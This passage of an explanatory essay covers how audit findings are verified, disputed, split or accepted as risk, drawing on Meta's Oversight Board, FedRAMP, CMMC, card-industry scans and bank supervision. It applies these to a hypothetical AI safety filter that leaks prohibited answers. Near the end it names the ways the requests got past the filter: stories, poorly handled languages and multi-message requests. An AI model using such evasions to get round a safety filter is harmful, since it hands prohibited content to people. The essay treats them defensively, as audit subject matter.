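Meta's labels are less informative than the Board's. On Meta's page *Oversight Board recommendations*, "Complete" covers both full and partial implementation, and a recommendation that Meta considers part of its existing work needs no update. In May 2026, for example, Meta answered a recommendation that its enforcement against dangerous misinformation in crises should not depend on signals from outside partners. It classed this as work it already does and promised no further updates. A reader of that page alone could not tell whether Meta was already doing this.

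The Board's grades are also biased, because some changes are much easier to prove than others. In December 2023, recommendations about the wording of Meta's rules made up 51% of those with proof of full or partial implementation, but only 28% of those in progress. For recommendations about enforcement, the shares were 29% and 47%. Shiffman and colleagues explain that anyone can read a revised rule, whereas Meta has to release internal data to prove a change in enforcement, and such changes also take longer to make. An AI developer would likewise find it easier to show that it has published a new safety policy than to prove that its filter lets less through.

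Even when Meta releases data, the data may not show whether a problem was fixed. In 2021 its systems removed an Indigenous artist's post as hate speech, and the Board recommended measuring how accurately moderators applied the exceptions that protect such posts. Meta said it had no ready sample and experts would have to label posts by hand. Thirteen months after the recommendation, it supplied a precision figure for its hate speech enforcement as a whole, which it called "consistently very high". In the Yellow Book's terms, that figure lacked relevance, because posts like the artist's are a tiny share of the total, and moderators could still have misjudged many of them even if the figure was correct.

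Another recommendation concerned posts about breast cancer symptoms, which Meta's software was removing as nudity. After improving the software, Meta reported that over 30 days in 2023 it had sent human reviewers 2,500 posts that the software would otherwise have removed. But it did not say how many breast cancer posts it was still removing, so the Board could not tell whether the improvement had fixed most of the problem or a small part of it. Meta also could not count the posts spared automatic removal since 2021, because its data retention rules meant it no longer had the records. The auditor in the filter case, by contrast, has a baseline of 2%.

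Sometimes the Board can find its own evidence. It recommended that Meta allow a slogan that protesters in Iran were using against the Supreme Leader, and restore the posts it had removed. Meta said it had, but offered no proof. The Board's staff searched public posts with Meta's CrowdTangle tool and found nearly 30% more posts with the slogan on Instagram after the decision, but no significant change on Facebook. The Instagram result supports Meta's claim, although the number of such posts also depends on events in Iran. The search does not show whether Meta cancelled the penalties on users' accounts, as the Board had also recommended.

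The strongest figures have a baseline and a denominator. The Oversight Board had criticised uneven response times in the channel Meta runs for outside organisations to report urgent cases. According to the Board, Meta resolved 69% of these cases within five days in the second quarter of 2022 and 81% two years later, even though it was receiving four times as much content. Meta supplied the data, but readers can see how large the improvement was and how much of the problem remains.

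### Who has to prove it, and how much

The auditor has to prove that a fault exists, but once the finding stands, there are good reasons to make the audited party prove that it has fixed the fault. The audited party holds most of the records and knows what it changed. Shiffman and colleagues favour this approach for social media platforms, arguing that it also gives a company a reason to share information.

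The burden of proof means little if a finding can close without proof. Meta's Oversight Board counts a recommendation as closed when Meta declines it or says it has finished. In December 2023, 29% of closed recommendations were ones Meta said it had finished but had not proved. Readers can see this from the Board's grade, which the Board can raise if Meta later supplies evidence, but by then Meta has stopped providing updates. A stricter rule would keep a finding open until the fix is verified, as GAO does.

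The stricter rule can be unfair to an audited party that has made the repair but cannot prove it. Meta cites privacy and security when it withholds data, and some of the data the Board wants do not exist. An auditor could also keep asking for more each time the audited party produced something. The remedy is to agree at the start on what will count as proof. In its checklist, GAO asks auditors what must happen before they can stop following up, and how and when they will test the repair. The Board now states in each recommendation what would count as implementation. For instance, when it recommended that moderators see every image in a post before making a decision, it said it would accept internal documents detailing the change to their screens. Such documents are a clear requirement and easy to provide, though they only show that the change is in place. Nobody in the filter case specified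 any proof, so the developer could in good faith offer a release record to an auditor who wanted a new test.

Auditors should ask for more proof when mistakenly closing a finding could do more harm. Under GAO's 1991 guide, auditors should at least compare the agency's plan with what they recommended and examine the documents for carrying it out, for every recommendation. For more significant recommendations, they should also test the agency's actions. If the agency has not implemented a key recommendation within a reasonable time, a second audit may be justified. GAO gives the safe operation of a nuclear plant as an example of a matter that can hardly receive too much emphasis.

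A filter that lets through 2% of what it should block could need different proof of a fix depending on what it blocks. If it blocks insults, a release record and a small test by the auditor might be enough. If it blocks instructions for making a biological weapon, one leaked answer could matter more than thousands of leaked insults, so the auditor should want a fresh test by people trying hard to get round the filter, and samples of traffic over a period. To protect people while this evidence is gathered, the developer can restrict the feature straight away and lift the restriction when the finding closes.

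For this to work, the auditor has to rate the severity of a finding before anyone argues about the repair. GAO wants the audited party to learn during the audit, or at the closing meeting at the latest, which recommendations are key. A developer that first hears of the rating when it submits its evidence will suspect the auditor of raising the standard of proof. If the developer can reopen the rating at that stage, it has an incentive to argue that the fault was always minor.

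Besides severity, weak internal controls are a reason to ask for more evidence. GAO considers evidence more reliable when the organisation that produced it has effective internal controls. Six months of clean logs from a developer with a good record of checking its own systems may deserve some trust. But if the finding was that the developer failed to log requests properly, the auditor would need to check the logging before accepting those logs as proof of anything else.

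## What happens when the audited party disputes a finding or fixes only part of it?

The filter's developer called the test unrealistic and then repaired part of the filter. In such a case, the auditor should assess the objection before the repair, because the objection affects how much repair is needed.

### What the two sides disagree about

A developer that says "the test was unrealistic" could mean several things. It may dispute the facts, arguing that the auditor sent the requests through an internal connection that users cannot reach, so the leaks might never happen in the product. It may dispute the standard, arguing that the 0.5% limit only ever covered everyday traffic. Or it may accept the 2% figure and the limit but argue that the leak matters less than the auditor thinks, because few people have the skill to write such requests. The auditor should ask the developer which of these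 it means.

Records and repeat tests settle a dispute over the facts. Here, someone can read the six answers. If two of them contain nothing prohibited, the rate falls to four in 300, or 1.3%, which is still over the limit. To get under it, the developer would have to show that five of the six contain nothing prohibited. Chance is also an unlikely explanation, since a filter that let through 0.5% of such requests would let through six or more out of 300 in fewer than one in 200 such tests. The auditor and the developer both want to be proved right, so a technically competent person independent of both should read the disputed answers.

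If the parties disagree about what the standard means, the useful evidence is its text and whatever the developer told customers about the limit before it knew the audit result. Normally whoever wrote a standard, or has the power to interpret it, decides what it means. That is awkward here because the developer would be interpreting a promise it wrote, after an auditor had accused it of breaking that promise. It seems fairer to ask what a customer reading the policy would have understood.

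A dispute over severity depends on how often the model answers prohibited requests and what those answers let people do. The developer knows how many such requests arrive. If the model answers 2% of them, that means 200 answers a day at 10,000 requests and one at 50. But an engineer usually can't say how much an answer would help someone build a weapon, and neither can most auditors, so the judgment of a specialist in that particular harm should carry the most weight.

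If the developer and the auditor disagree only about how to fix a problem, the developer should normally choose the fix, as an audited federal agency does, but the auditor still has to test whether it works.

### How a dispute can end

| Outcome | When it fits | What happens to the finding |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal | The fault never existed, or the standard did not apply | The auditor removes it and records why |
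| Reduced severity | The fault is real but would do less harm than the auditor thought | It stays open, usually with a later deadline |
| Compensating control | A different safeguard gives about the same protection | It can close once someone has tested the substitute |
| Partial closure | The audited party has fixed some separable parts | Those parts close and the remainder stays open |
| Risk acceptance | A named person with the authority to do so decides to bear the remaining risk | The fault remains, and schemes differ on whether to call the finding open |
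| Escalation | The two sides cannot agree | It stays open while someone more senior, or outside, decides |

Withdrawing a finding and accepting its risk are easy to confuse because the audited party stops repairs in both cases. But a fault exists only when the risk is accepted, so a customer can't tell whether there is one if the record marks both outcomes as "closed".

GAO keeps a partly implemented recommendation open as a whole, which is safe but gives the audited party no credit for what it has done. Splitting the finding gives that credit, but a developer could then split off the easy parts, close them, and misleadingly announce that it has dealt with 80% of its audit findings. The auditor should therefore decide where to split the finding, and do so before the repair starts.

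### The dated list of unfixed weaknesses

Scanning software produces many security findings, some of them wrong, so people in cybersecurity have had to write procedures for most of these outcomes. US agencies and their suppliers list unfixed weaknesses in a plan of action and milestones (POA&M). This works well for partial repairs because the remaining work has an entry and a date.

FedRAMP, the government programme that checks cloud services for federal agencies, has long required a plan for fixing audit findings. The procedure in its *Plan of Action and Milestones (POA&M)*, which the programme is now replacing, gives providers 30 days to fix critical and high risks, 90 days for moderate ones and 180 for low ones. Providers must list every risk their outside assessor reported. Each entry needs at least two dated milestones, according to *FedRAMP POA&M Template*, a guide from Knox Systems,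 which sells compliance services. Providers cannot alter a listed milestone and must record any change in a separate column, so readers can see when a deadline slips.

If the repair depends on a supplier that hasn't produced a patch yet, the entry stays open. The provider must ask the supplier about the patch at least monthly and reduce a high risk to moderate by other means within 30 days. An AI developer that buys its filter from another company could be in the same position.

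The list is weaker on closure. When a provider fixes a problem after the assessor has delivered the report, it moves the entry to a "closed" tab. The entry may be closed on the provider's word until the assessor confirms the fix at the next annual assessment.

### FedRAMP's deviation requests and the 2026 rules

Under the older procedure, a provider that thought the normal rules should not apply to a weakness filed a deviation request. It could claim that the weakness did not exist (a false positive). It could ask for a risk adjustment, arguing that compensating controls or other circumstances made the weakness less dangerous than its scanner rating. It could also claim an operational requirement, meaning that it could not fix the weakness, often because the fix would stop the service from working or because the maker of a component did not intend to fix it.

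A finding accepted as a false positive moved to the closed tab. An operational requirement stayed open even after approval, and the provider had to reassess it periodically. FedRAMP would not approve an operational requirement for a high risk, although the provider could first reduce the risk by other means. No type of request covered a dispute over the standard itself.

The provider's assessor could validate a deviation request during the assessment. Otherwise the agency's authorizing official, who decides whether the agency may use the service, decided on the request. FedRAMP's *Continuous Monitoring Playbook* has these officials review the provider's list every month and approve deviation requests. The *FedRAMP Vulnerability Deviation Request Procedure* of one provider, the software company GitLab, treats the approval as risk acceptance by its sponsoring agency. So the person who accepted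 the risk worked for the organisation whose information was at stake.

FedRAMP proposed a different approach in August 2025, tried it on a faster certification track called 20x, and wrote it into new consolidated rules on 24 June 2026. It had planned to make the approach compulsory in June 2027, but brought the date forward to 7 December 2026 after CISA, the government's cybersecurity agency, ordered federal agencies to prioritise repairs by actual risk (FedRAMP, 2026). Cloud services that aren't ready can keep their certification until 7 March 2027 under a corrective action plan, with notice to all agencies, after which FedRAMP will revoke it.

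FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Evaluation and Reporting* (2026) sets new rules for judging weaknesses, and its *Vulnerability Detection and Response* (2026) sets new rules for repairing them. Together they move most of the decisions to the provider.

| Question | Older procedure | 2026 rules |
|---|---|---|
| Is the finding a false positive? | The provider claims it, and the assessor or an agency official must agree | The provider decides |
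| How serious is it? | The scanner's rating stands unless the assessor or an agency official agrees to lower it | The provider rates the likely impact on agencies from N0 (almost none) to N5 |
| What if the provider won't fix it? | It needs approval, which is unavailable for high risks | The provider labels it an "accepted vulnerability" and explains why |
| How long does the provider have? | 30, 90 or 180 days to repair it | Between 12 hours and 192 days to lower its impact |
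| What does the agency do? | It approves or rejects the request | It reviews the provider's reports and decides whether to go on using the service |

FedRAMP's new deadlines allow for partial repair. They distinguish mitigation, which reduces a weakness's risk, from remediation, which removes the weakness. For example, if attackers could probably exploit a weakness over the internet in a service with the common Class C certification, the provider should lower its rating within four days if it is rated N4, or 16 days if it is rated N3. The provider may never have to remove the weakness if it makes the remaining risk negligible. But if CISA lists a weakness as one that attackers are already exploiting, the provider should remove it by CISA's deadline, even after fully mitigating it.

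A provider must also label as accepted any weakness that it has not fully mitigated or removed within 192 days, and it must give its reasons in writing. This stops it from leaving a weakness marked "in progress" for years.

Under FedRAMP's new rules, the provider's own rating of a weakness largely determines whether anyone outside checks it. FedRAMP advises agencies to review accepted and overdue weaknesses only if the provider has rated them above N2, with exceptions such as higher-risk systems. Even then, an accepted weakness generally needs review only when it joins the list or when the agency reassesses its own risks. A provider can therefore rate an awkward weakness N2 and accept it with little chance that an agency will review it. The new rules also do not repeat the old ban on leaving high risks unfixed, although FedRAMP says providers at Class C and above should treat the worst internet-facing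 weaknesses as reportable incidents until they have reduced them.

The change is reasonable because the provider knows how its system fits together and, according to FedRAMP, most of the weaknesses scanners find are unlikely to be exploitable. FedRAMP also plans to shift assessors' work from reviewing documents towards checking processes and outcomes, so an assessor might notice a provider that habitually underrates its weaknesses. Otherwise, FedRAMP expects careless judgements to show up as security incidents, and warns that reckless or deliberate ones will count against a provider's certification. That deterrent would work less well for AI, because a leaked answer looks like ordinary traffic and is harder to detect than an intrusion.

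AI companies are already coming under these rules. Will (2026) reported in November, in *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full 'Class C' certification*, that the AI search company Perplexity was the first to complete the full 20x process at Class C. The certification covers the security of Perplexity's cloud service and does not show whether its answers are safe.

### A conditional pass from the Pentagon

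The Pentagon gives its contractors less discretion. Under its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), contractors that hold sensitive but unclassified government information must show that they protect it. eCFR's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024) lists 110 security requirements for Level 2, taken from a National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) standard. A contractor that fails some of them can still get a conditional pass, and under the related purchasing rule in the Federal Register, the Pentagon can award it a contract on that basis.

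CustomsMobile's *Plan of Action and Milestones requirements*, a reprint of the regulation, lists the conditions under which a contractor may postpone security requirements. The contractor must score at least 88 out of 110 (80%). Each requirement is worth one, three or five points, and the contractor may postpone only those worth one, with an exception for a company that encrypts its data using software that lacks federal validation. It can therefore postpone at most 22 requirements. It also may not postpone any of six named requirements, such as having a security plan for the system or keeping logs of physical access. Without the other conditions, a contractor could reach 80% while lacking the most important safeguards.

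An assessment must then confirm the repairs within 180 days, or the conditional status expires. Unlike a federal agency that ignores its inspector general, a CMMC contractor that does nothing loses its status automatically. These conditions do not allow a contractor to accept the risk instead of making the repairs, which is reasonable because the information belongs to the government.

The closing assessment covers only the requirements the contractor failed, so it would miss a safeguard that broke in the meantime. Government assessors carry out this assessment at Level 3, the highest level. At Level 2, an authorised outside firm does it if such a firm certified the contractor, and a contractor that assessed itself also checks its own repairs.

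That last arrangement is the usual one for now. The Department of War's *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026), a Pentagon release, announced on 13 July the suspension of the phase due to begin on 10 November, which was to make outside certification a normal condition of Level 2 contracts. During the pause, officials writing contract requirements may ask only for self-assessments, though the government will still carry out some assessments itself, according to the law firm Pillsbury's summary, *DoD CMMC Phase II*.

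Small firms in particular had complained about the cost. SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026) reported that the Pentagon received more than 1,100 responses to its review, over half of them in favour of the pause. Those who respond to such requests are mostly those who bear the cost, so this is weak evidence about whether outside checks were worthwhile. Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported that the Pentagon's task force outlined short- and medium-term changes in late October. The minimum score and the 180-day limit are still useful models, but they mean less if the contractor assesses itself.

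### Disputed scans in the card industry

Companies that handle payment card data must have an approved outside firm scan their internet-facing systems at least every three months. The Payment Card Industry Security Standards Council, founded by the big card brands, approves the firms and sets the procedure in its *Approved Scanning Vendors Program Guide*. A company normally fails the scan if it has a weakness that scores 4.0 or more out of 10 on the standard severity scale.

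The customer can dispute a result by arguing that the weakness does not exist, that the score is wrong or that a compensating control deals with it. It must send written evidence, such as configuration files or a list of installed patches, explain when, where and how it obtained the evidence, and attest that the evidence is accurate and complete. The scanning firm decides the dispute and must put its conclusion in the report, which it must not let the customer edit. The customer can appeal within the firm but not to the Council.

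The Council also does not let a firm carry a successful dispute forward to the next quarterly scan. The customer has to submit its evidence again, and the firm has to evaluate it again. This is tedious for a company whose system hasn't changed, but it prevents an exemption granted in March from covering a system rebuilt in May. The rule is a good one to copy for AI audits because a developer may release several versions of a model in a year. A weakness of the Council's system is that the customer chooses and pays the scanning firm.

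The industry's main security standard is also unusually specific about compensating controls. A compensating control must meet the intent and rigour of the requirement it replaces and provide a similar level of defence. It must go beyond what other requirements demand, so a company can't offer something it already had to do. It must also address any additional risk from not following the original requirement.

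In the filter case, staff reviews of suspicious accounts would have difficulty meeting these tests. A reviewer sees an account after the model has answered, whereas the filter is supposed to prevent the answer. Suspending the account the next day might be nearly as good if the prohibited requests are for insults, but not if they are for weapon instructions, because the person would already have them. The auditor could also check how many of the six successful requests the reviewers would have noticed, and how quickly.

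### When management accepts the risk

Disputes inside a company follow a different route because no outside firm or agency decides them. The Institute of Internal Auditors, the profession's international body, sets the rules in its *Global Internal Audit Standards*, which took effect in January 2025. Internal auditors are employees or contractors who audit their own organisation, and the head of internal audit normally reports to both the board and management.

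If internal auditors and management disagree about a recommendation or an action plan, the auditors must follow an established method that lets both sides state their positions and reasons and that leads to a resolution. The auditors must then confirm that management has done what it agreed to do, by asking about progress, carrying out follow-up assessments according to the risk, and updating a tracking system. They should do more of this for more significant findings. If management has missed its deadlines, the auditors must obtain and document an explanation and discuss it with the head of internal audit, who decides whether management has in effect accepted a risk through delay or inaction. This is useful because managers who have decided to live with a fault seldom say so and are more likely to keep postponing the repair.

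If the head of internal audit concludes that management has accepted more risk than the organisation tolerates, they must raise it with senior management, and then with the board if senior management does not resolve it. The Institute adds that the head of internal audit is not responsible for resolving the risk. The auditor can therefore make sure that the board knows, but the board can still decide to do nothing.

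The Institute's procedure uses the organisation's own risk tolerance as its standard throughout. If an AI company's board has decided that a 2% leak is tolerable, its head of internal audit has nothing to escalate. The procedure protects directors from managers who hide risks from them, and was not written to protect people outside the company from risks the directors accept.

### May a developer accept a risk that falls on the public?

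A company can accept risks that it will bear itself, such as lost sales or a fine. The leaking filter is different because a misused answer might harm people who have not agreed to the risk, and the developer's board can't consent for them by signing a statement.

The security schemes mostly avoid this problem by giving the decision to someone connected to the people who would be harmed. Under FedRAMP's older procedure, an agency official approved the exception. That official also accepted risks for citizens whose records the agency held, but did so as a public servant overseen by Congress. The Pentagon limits which fixes its contractors may postpone because the information belongs to the government. Under FedRAMP's new rules the provider accepts the risk, but the agencies are at least told about it and can stop using the service. Someone harmed by a leaked answer may not be a customer, and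 so may not have that option.

A developer may sometimes accept such a risk. No filter catches everything, so a developer that could accept no risk could never release the model. Carmakers and drug companies also sell products that sometimes hurt people, and people don't expect the risk to be zero. The developer had already accepted some risk when it set the 0.5% limit, which it did alone.

But the limit was public, so customers could read it, and critics or a regulator could object that it was too high. If the board privately accepts 2% after the audit, they lose that chance, while the published policy still promises 0.5%. At a minimum, the developer should have to publish the higher figure and its reasons for accepting it. The European Union already requires its largest platforms to justify in writing any refusal to carry out an auditor's recommendation. Written reasons can expose a bad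 decision, but publishing them does not give the company authority over other people's safety.

Where that authority should come from depends on how severe the harm could be. For minor harms, publication and the ordinary law are probably enough. For harms that could kill many people, there is a strong case for a public authority to set the limit, because the company gets the revenue from a release and could never compensate the victims in full. Officials may know less than the developer about how the model works, but they can set the limit and leave the developer to decide how to meet it. Where no public authority has set a limit, an auditor should list the risk as accepted by the company and keep the finding open. It would also help to adopt two rules from FedRAMP's older procedure, which did not allow exceptions for high risks and required providers to revisit the exceptions it did allow.

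### What the auditor could record about the filter

Suppose that three of the six successful requests were hidden inside a story, two were in a language that the filter handles badly, and one was spread over several messages. The developer has adjusted the filter for the first two types and has done nothing about the third.

The auditor first checks the objection against the wording of the policy. If the policy sets a limit for "prohibited requests" without qualification, the finding stands. If it says "in ordinary use", the auditor should withdraw the claim that the developer broke its limit, unless the requests do resemble ordinary use. The 2% figure would still measure how well the filter works against determined users, and the auditor could report it as that.

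If the finding stands, the auditor can test the two repaired types with fresh requests and close those parts if they pass. The rest is harder to decide. If only the last of the six requests still got through, the leak rate on this test would be one in 300, or 0.33%, which is below the limit. The developer could then argue that the whole finding should close, even though the filter has a known hole and anyone who learns of it can use it every time.

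These two problems are better recorded as separate findings. The original finding, on the overall rate, can close if a larger test confirms that the filter meets its limit. The auditor can then open a second finding on requests spread over several messages and rate it by what such requests could extract. If they yield only insults, the developer might reasonably be allowed to accept the risk until its next release, when it would have to argue the point again. If they yield help with weapons, the auditor should not close the finding just because the developer accepts the risk, and the developer could switch off long conversations on those topics while it works on a repair. If the developer refuses, the auditor can go to the board, and to a regulator if one has jurisdiction and the contract allows it.

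The customer could then get a much better answer than yes or no. For example, they could learn that the overall leak rate is awaiting a larger test, that the stories and language problems have been fixed and retested, and that the problem with requests over several messages is still open at high severity, with a repair due on 1 March and the developer disputing the rating.

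## Must a fix be shown to last before the finding is closed?

In the filter case, the customer might hear that the developer has fixed two of the leaks and the auditor has retested them. The retest covers one version of the filter on one day, and the developer may replace that version next month. So the auditor must either close those parts of the finding now or wait to see whether the repair holds. US bank supervisors face the same choice. In October 2025 the Federal Reserve, which supervises many banks, told its examiners to stop waiting to see whether a repair holds before closing a finding.

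### How a bank finding moves towards closure

The Federal Reserve Board in Washington sets supervisory policy, and twelve regional Reserve Banks carry out most of the examinations. Examiners who find a serious fault issue a "matter requiring attention", or a "matter requiring immediate attention" if it is urgent. Unlike a GAO recommendation, both require the bank to act. Supervisors keep these findings confidential, so the bank's customers normally don't hear about them.

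Suppose examiners discover that a bank uses three-year-old figures to estimate how much money its depositors would withdraw in a panic. They send the bank a letter with a deadline, as Federal Reserve OIG's *The Board’s and Reserve Banks’ Practices for Following Up* (2026) describes. The bank replies with a plan, perhaps to update the figures every quarter. After doing the work, it has its internal auditors validate the repair and sends the evidence to the examiners, who close the finding or ask for more. A bank that needs longer must apply formally, with reasons, new dates and interim milestones. If it still doesn't fix the fault, the supervisor can take an enforcement action, such as an order restricting its business.

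Internal auditors can confirm within weeks that the bank has written a sensible procedure and refreshed the figures once. They can't yet know whether staff will refresh them again next quarter, when the letter is no longer getting attention. Auditors call the first a question of design effectiveness (whether the safeguard would work if staff applied it as written) and the second a question of operating effectiveness (whether it worked in practice over a period).

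### What examiners used to check

FHFA OIG's *FHFA Requires the Enterprises’ Internal Audit Functions to Validate Remediation* (2018) sets out the older rules. The Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA) supervises Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two government-backed companies that buy mortgages from lenders. Its inspector general wanted to compare the agency's methods with those of the bank supervisors.

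Federal Reserve examiners could rely on a bank's internal audit to check a repair only if the most recent examination had rated the audit effective. They still had to review the relevant working papers and, if necessary, meet the auditors who wrote them. If the rating was poor, they had to check the repair themselves or in some other way. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, expected its examiners to establish that a repair was effective and sustainable.

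FHFA similarly expected the internal auditors at Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac to make sure that someone had tested the fixes for higher-risk problems over "an appropriate period of time". FHFA gave no number of days, which is sensible because the period depends on how often the safeguard operates. A check that runs every night produces 30 results in a month. The bank's quarterly refresh produces one result in three months, so an examiner who wants to see it happen four times must wait about a year.

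### The Federal Reserve's new principles

*Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles* (Aiken and Williams, 2025) told Federal Reserve staff to change how they close findings. Aiken and Williams were then the acting heads of the Board's supervision division. *Updated Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles* (Guynn and Williams, 2026) replaced that memo with a more detailed one on 21 April 2026.

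| Question | Earlier guidance | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| When do examiners rely on internal audit? | Only if they have rated it effective | When they have rated it satisfactory | Unless staff have found it ineffective or unsatisfactory, the bank has none, or it has not validated the fix |
| Do they look at its work on the particular fix? | Yes, by reviewing working papers | Not stated | Yes, they assess the validation and rely on it if it is satisfactory |
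| Can closure wait for proof that the fix lasts? | Left to examiners' judgement | No | No, and examiners should not test for it |
| What happens after closure? | Left to examiners' judgement | They monitor whether the fix lasts and hold the bank to account | They issue a new finding, or act more forcefully, if the fix fails |

Under the April memo, examiners must rely on a bank's internal audit unless it has a bad rating. Previously, they could rely on it only if it had a good one. The new rule matters for a bank whose internal audit has changed since it was last examined. However, Guynn and Williams restored the duty to assess each validation, which the October memo had left out.

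They also dropped the instruction to monitor a fix after closure. An examiner may still notice during ordinary work that the problem has returned, but nobody is assigned to check.

New findings have also become harder to issue. Under the April memo, staff can issue one on safety grounds only if the fault would create "a significant probability of significant harm" to the bank's financial condition, or has already caused such harm. Breaches of law are a separate ground. Skipping two quarterly refreshes would probably not meet the safety threshold. And if the bank notices the relapse itself and promptly starts to fix it, staff should normally make only a nonbinding observation. This rewards candour, but it also lets a bank allow the same repair to lapse without ever receiving a second binding finding. The Federal Reserve has applied the higher threshold to old findings too. In early 2026 its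 staff began reviewing every open finding to decide whether to keep it, close it, downgrade it to an observation or eliminate it.

Other supervisors have moved in the same direction. The OCC's *Unsafe or Unsound Practices and Matters Requiring Attention* (2026) announced a joint rule with the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation that narrows the grounds for issuing these findings. According to a summary by the law firm Jones Day, *Final OCC/FDIC Rule Provides Greater Transparency and Consistency* (2026), the OCC's revised manuals also let it end an enforcement action once the bank is in "substantial compliance".

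### The case for closing quickly

The best evidence of delay comes from the Federal Reserve's inspector general, whose evaluators chose 15 findings at 13 large banks supervised from Chicago, Cleveland and New York. Six came from horizontal reviews, in which examiners study the same topic at several banks at once. After the banks submitted their evidence, examiners took several months to close five of these findings and about six weeks to close the sixth. The other nine findings each concerned one bank. Six of those were still open, and the evaluators noticed no pattern of delay in the three that had closed.

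The sample is small and the evaluators picked it by judgement, so five out of six is not a reliable rate for the whole system. Examiners also said they often had to ask banks for more information, so some submissions may have been incomplete. But several staff members told the evaluators that such delays were common. The Federal Reserve could not easily check this, because its database was poor at producing reports. When a senior officer asked how long validation took, staff had to collect the dates by hand.

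When examiners are slow to review the evidence of a repair, a faulty repair goes unnoticed and the problem continues. If the repair is good, the delay keeps the bank under criticism for something it has put right, and its managers learn that finishing early brings no benefit. The consultancy Forvis Mazars adds in *FRB's New Supervisory Operating Principles* that examiners often repeated internal audit's work long after internal audit had finished. Forvis Mazars sells help with validation to banks, but the inspector general's cases support its claim about the timing.

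Lawyers for the banks also favour finality. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Federal Reserve Board Clarifies and Amplifies Supervisory Operating Principles* welcomes prompt termination as a way to get banks "out of the penalty box" and stop unresolved findings piling up. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, argued more broadly in a statement reported by Newsday that focusing on material financial risks would make supervision more effective. Examiners have limited time, and rechecking old fixes leaves them less of it to look for new problems.

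These are good arguments for faster decisions, but they don't justify a ban on testing whether a fix lasts. The inspector general attributed most of the delay to examiners, who often left the evidence until the next annual review, and to the three groups of officials who then had to coordinate before anyone could close the finding. The Federal Reserve could have dealt with that by giving examiners 60 days to answer. Running a new procedure for two more quarters makes a bank more reliable in a way that waiting for an examiner to open its file does not.

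### Michael Barr's objections

Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor who previously held Bowman's post, criticized the approach three weeks after the October memo in *The Case for Strong, Effective Banking Supervision* (Barr, 2025). He objected that banks themselves would decide when to lift a finding, because internal audit would replace the examiners' own validation. The April memo partly addresses this by requiring examiners to assess what internal audit did. But examiners will still be reading the bank employees' account of a test, and will normally not run their own.

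Barr pointed to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac as a precedent. FHFA had their internal auditors validate repairs, and its inspector general's *FHFA's Adoption of Clear Guidance* (2018) reviews what FHFA's examiners then did in a sample of 22 of 78 closed findings. In nine, the examiners' main papers cited only internal audit's tests. In eleven, the examiners had reviewed internal audit's work but identified no particular test by anyone. They did their own testing in two, and in one of those they seem to have tested only part of the repair.

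The precedent is weaker than Barr suggested in one respect. FHFA had never reached an overall conclusion on the quality of the two companies' internal audit, and its inspector general was mainly worried about relying on internal audit without such a conclusion. The Federal Reserve does rate internal audit. However, the inspector general also stressed that a good rating would not justify substituting internal audit's validation for the examiners' independent assessment. FHFA had rejected two of the recommendations partly because it feared that a good rating would lead examiners to make that substitution.

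It therefore matters how current the rating is. An official told the Federal Reserve's inspector general that examiners review a bank's internal audit roughly once every three years. The inspector general urged the Board to consider more frequent reviews, now that so much depends on them, but made no formal recommendation because the approach had just changed. Barr added that the Board planned to cut its supervision staff by 30% by the end of 2026, which will make more frequent reviews harder. He also said the new approach would not extend to consumer compliance, so examiners there should continue to check repairs themselves.

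### What was open when Silicon Valley Bank failed

Silicon Valley Bank failed on 10 March 2023 after a run on its deposits. The Federal Reserve's review of the failure listed 31 findings open at the bank and its parent company that day, excluding four on consumer compliance. Twelve of the 31 required immediate attention. Fifteen had been open for at least 16 months, and the oldest dated from June 2019.

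Twenty of the listed findings concerned governance and controls, mostly information technology and data. Only six concerned liquidity, the bank's ability to pay depositors who want their money, and examiners did not issue the finding on modelling interest rate risk until November 2022. That supports Bowman's complaint about distraction. Barr replies that weak management rarely shows up first as a shortage of money, and examiners did issue urgent findings about the bank's board, risk management and internal audit in May 2022.

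The list shows that an open finding protects nobody if the supervisor doesn't press for the repair. Because these findings were all open, the list is not evidence that closing findings early is dangerous. When it announced the review, the Federal Reserve (2023) acknowledged that its supervisors had not done enough after identifying vulnerabilities. Staff told the reviewers they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before acting. An informal enforcement agreement was still in draft when the bank collapsed.

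The case bears on the new principles through internal audit. Supervisors rated the parent company's risk management satisfactory every year from 2017 to 2021, and that rating covers internal audit. After the urgent finding of May 2022, examiners carried out a fuller examination and concluded that October that internal audit was not fully effective, with material weaknesses in how it assessed risks and carried out audits. If the April 2026 memo had applied earlier, examiners would have been expected to rely on this department until May 2022, unless a particular validation looked poor on paper. The bank had grown very fast in the meantime, and its internal audit was no longer adequate for its size.

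The dispute continued in October 2026, when the Senate Banking Committee's top Democrat urged regulators to scrap the new limits on examiners and warned that the limits could obstruct the oversight needed to keep up with risks from AI, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*.

### Wells Fargo and review in two stages

The Federal Reserve had earlier used a method that avoids much of this dilemma. Its *Order to Cease and Desist* (2018), to which Wells Fargo consented after a series of scandals over its treatment of customers, barred the bank from growing beyond the total assets it held at the end of 2017. The bank had to write plans for better governance and risk management, get them approved and carry them out. Independent experts acceptable to the Reserve Bank would then review the work. Retail Banker International reported at the time that the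 cap would end after the first satisfactory review, and that a second review would assess whether the improvements were effective and sustainable.

The first review was due by 30 September 2018, but the bank repeatedly submitted materially incomplete plans despite consistent feedback from Federal Reserve staff, according to a staff report from the House Financial Services Committee Democrats (2020). The Federal Reserve (2025) did not lift the cap until 3 June 2025, after examining the third-party assessments and completing its own, and it kept the rest of the order in place. The Federal Reserve (2026) ended the order on 5 March 2026, once the bank had completed both outside reviews and shown that its new programme worked.

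The bank got relief from the heaviest restriction nine months before closure. A supervisor who can only mark a finding "open" or "closed" must either punish a bank that has done most of the work or give up its leverage over what remains. The Federal Reserve avoided both by splitting the decision. The cap also gave the bank a reason to finish, whereas supervisory letters and open findings evidently did not give Silicon Valley Bank one.

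Eight years is a very long time, and the public record doesn't show how much of it came from the bank's poor plans and how much from demanding supervisors. Few findings justify two outside reviews and a cap on growth, but the sequence is easy to copy on a smaller scale.

### Two rules from company audit
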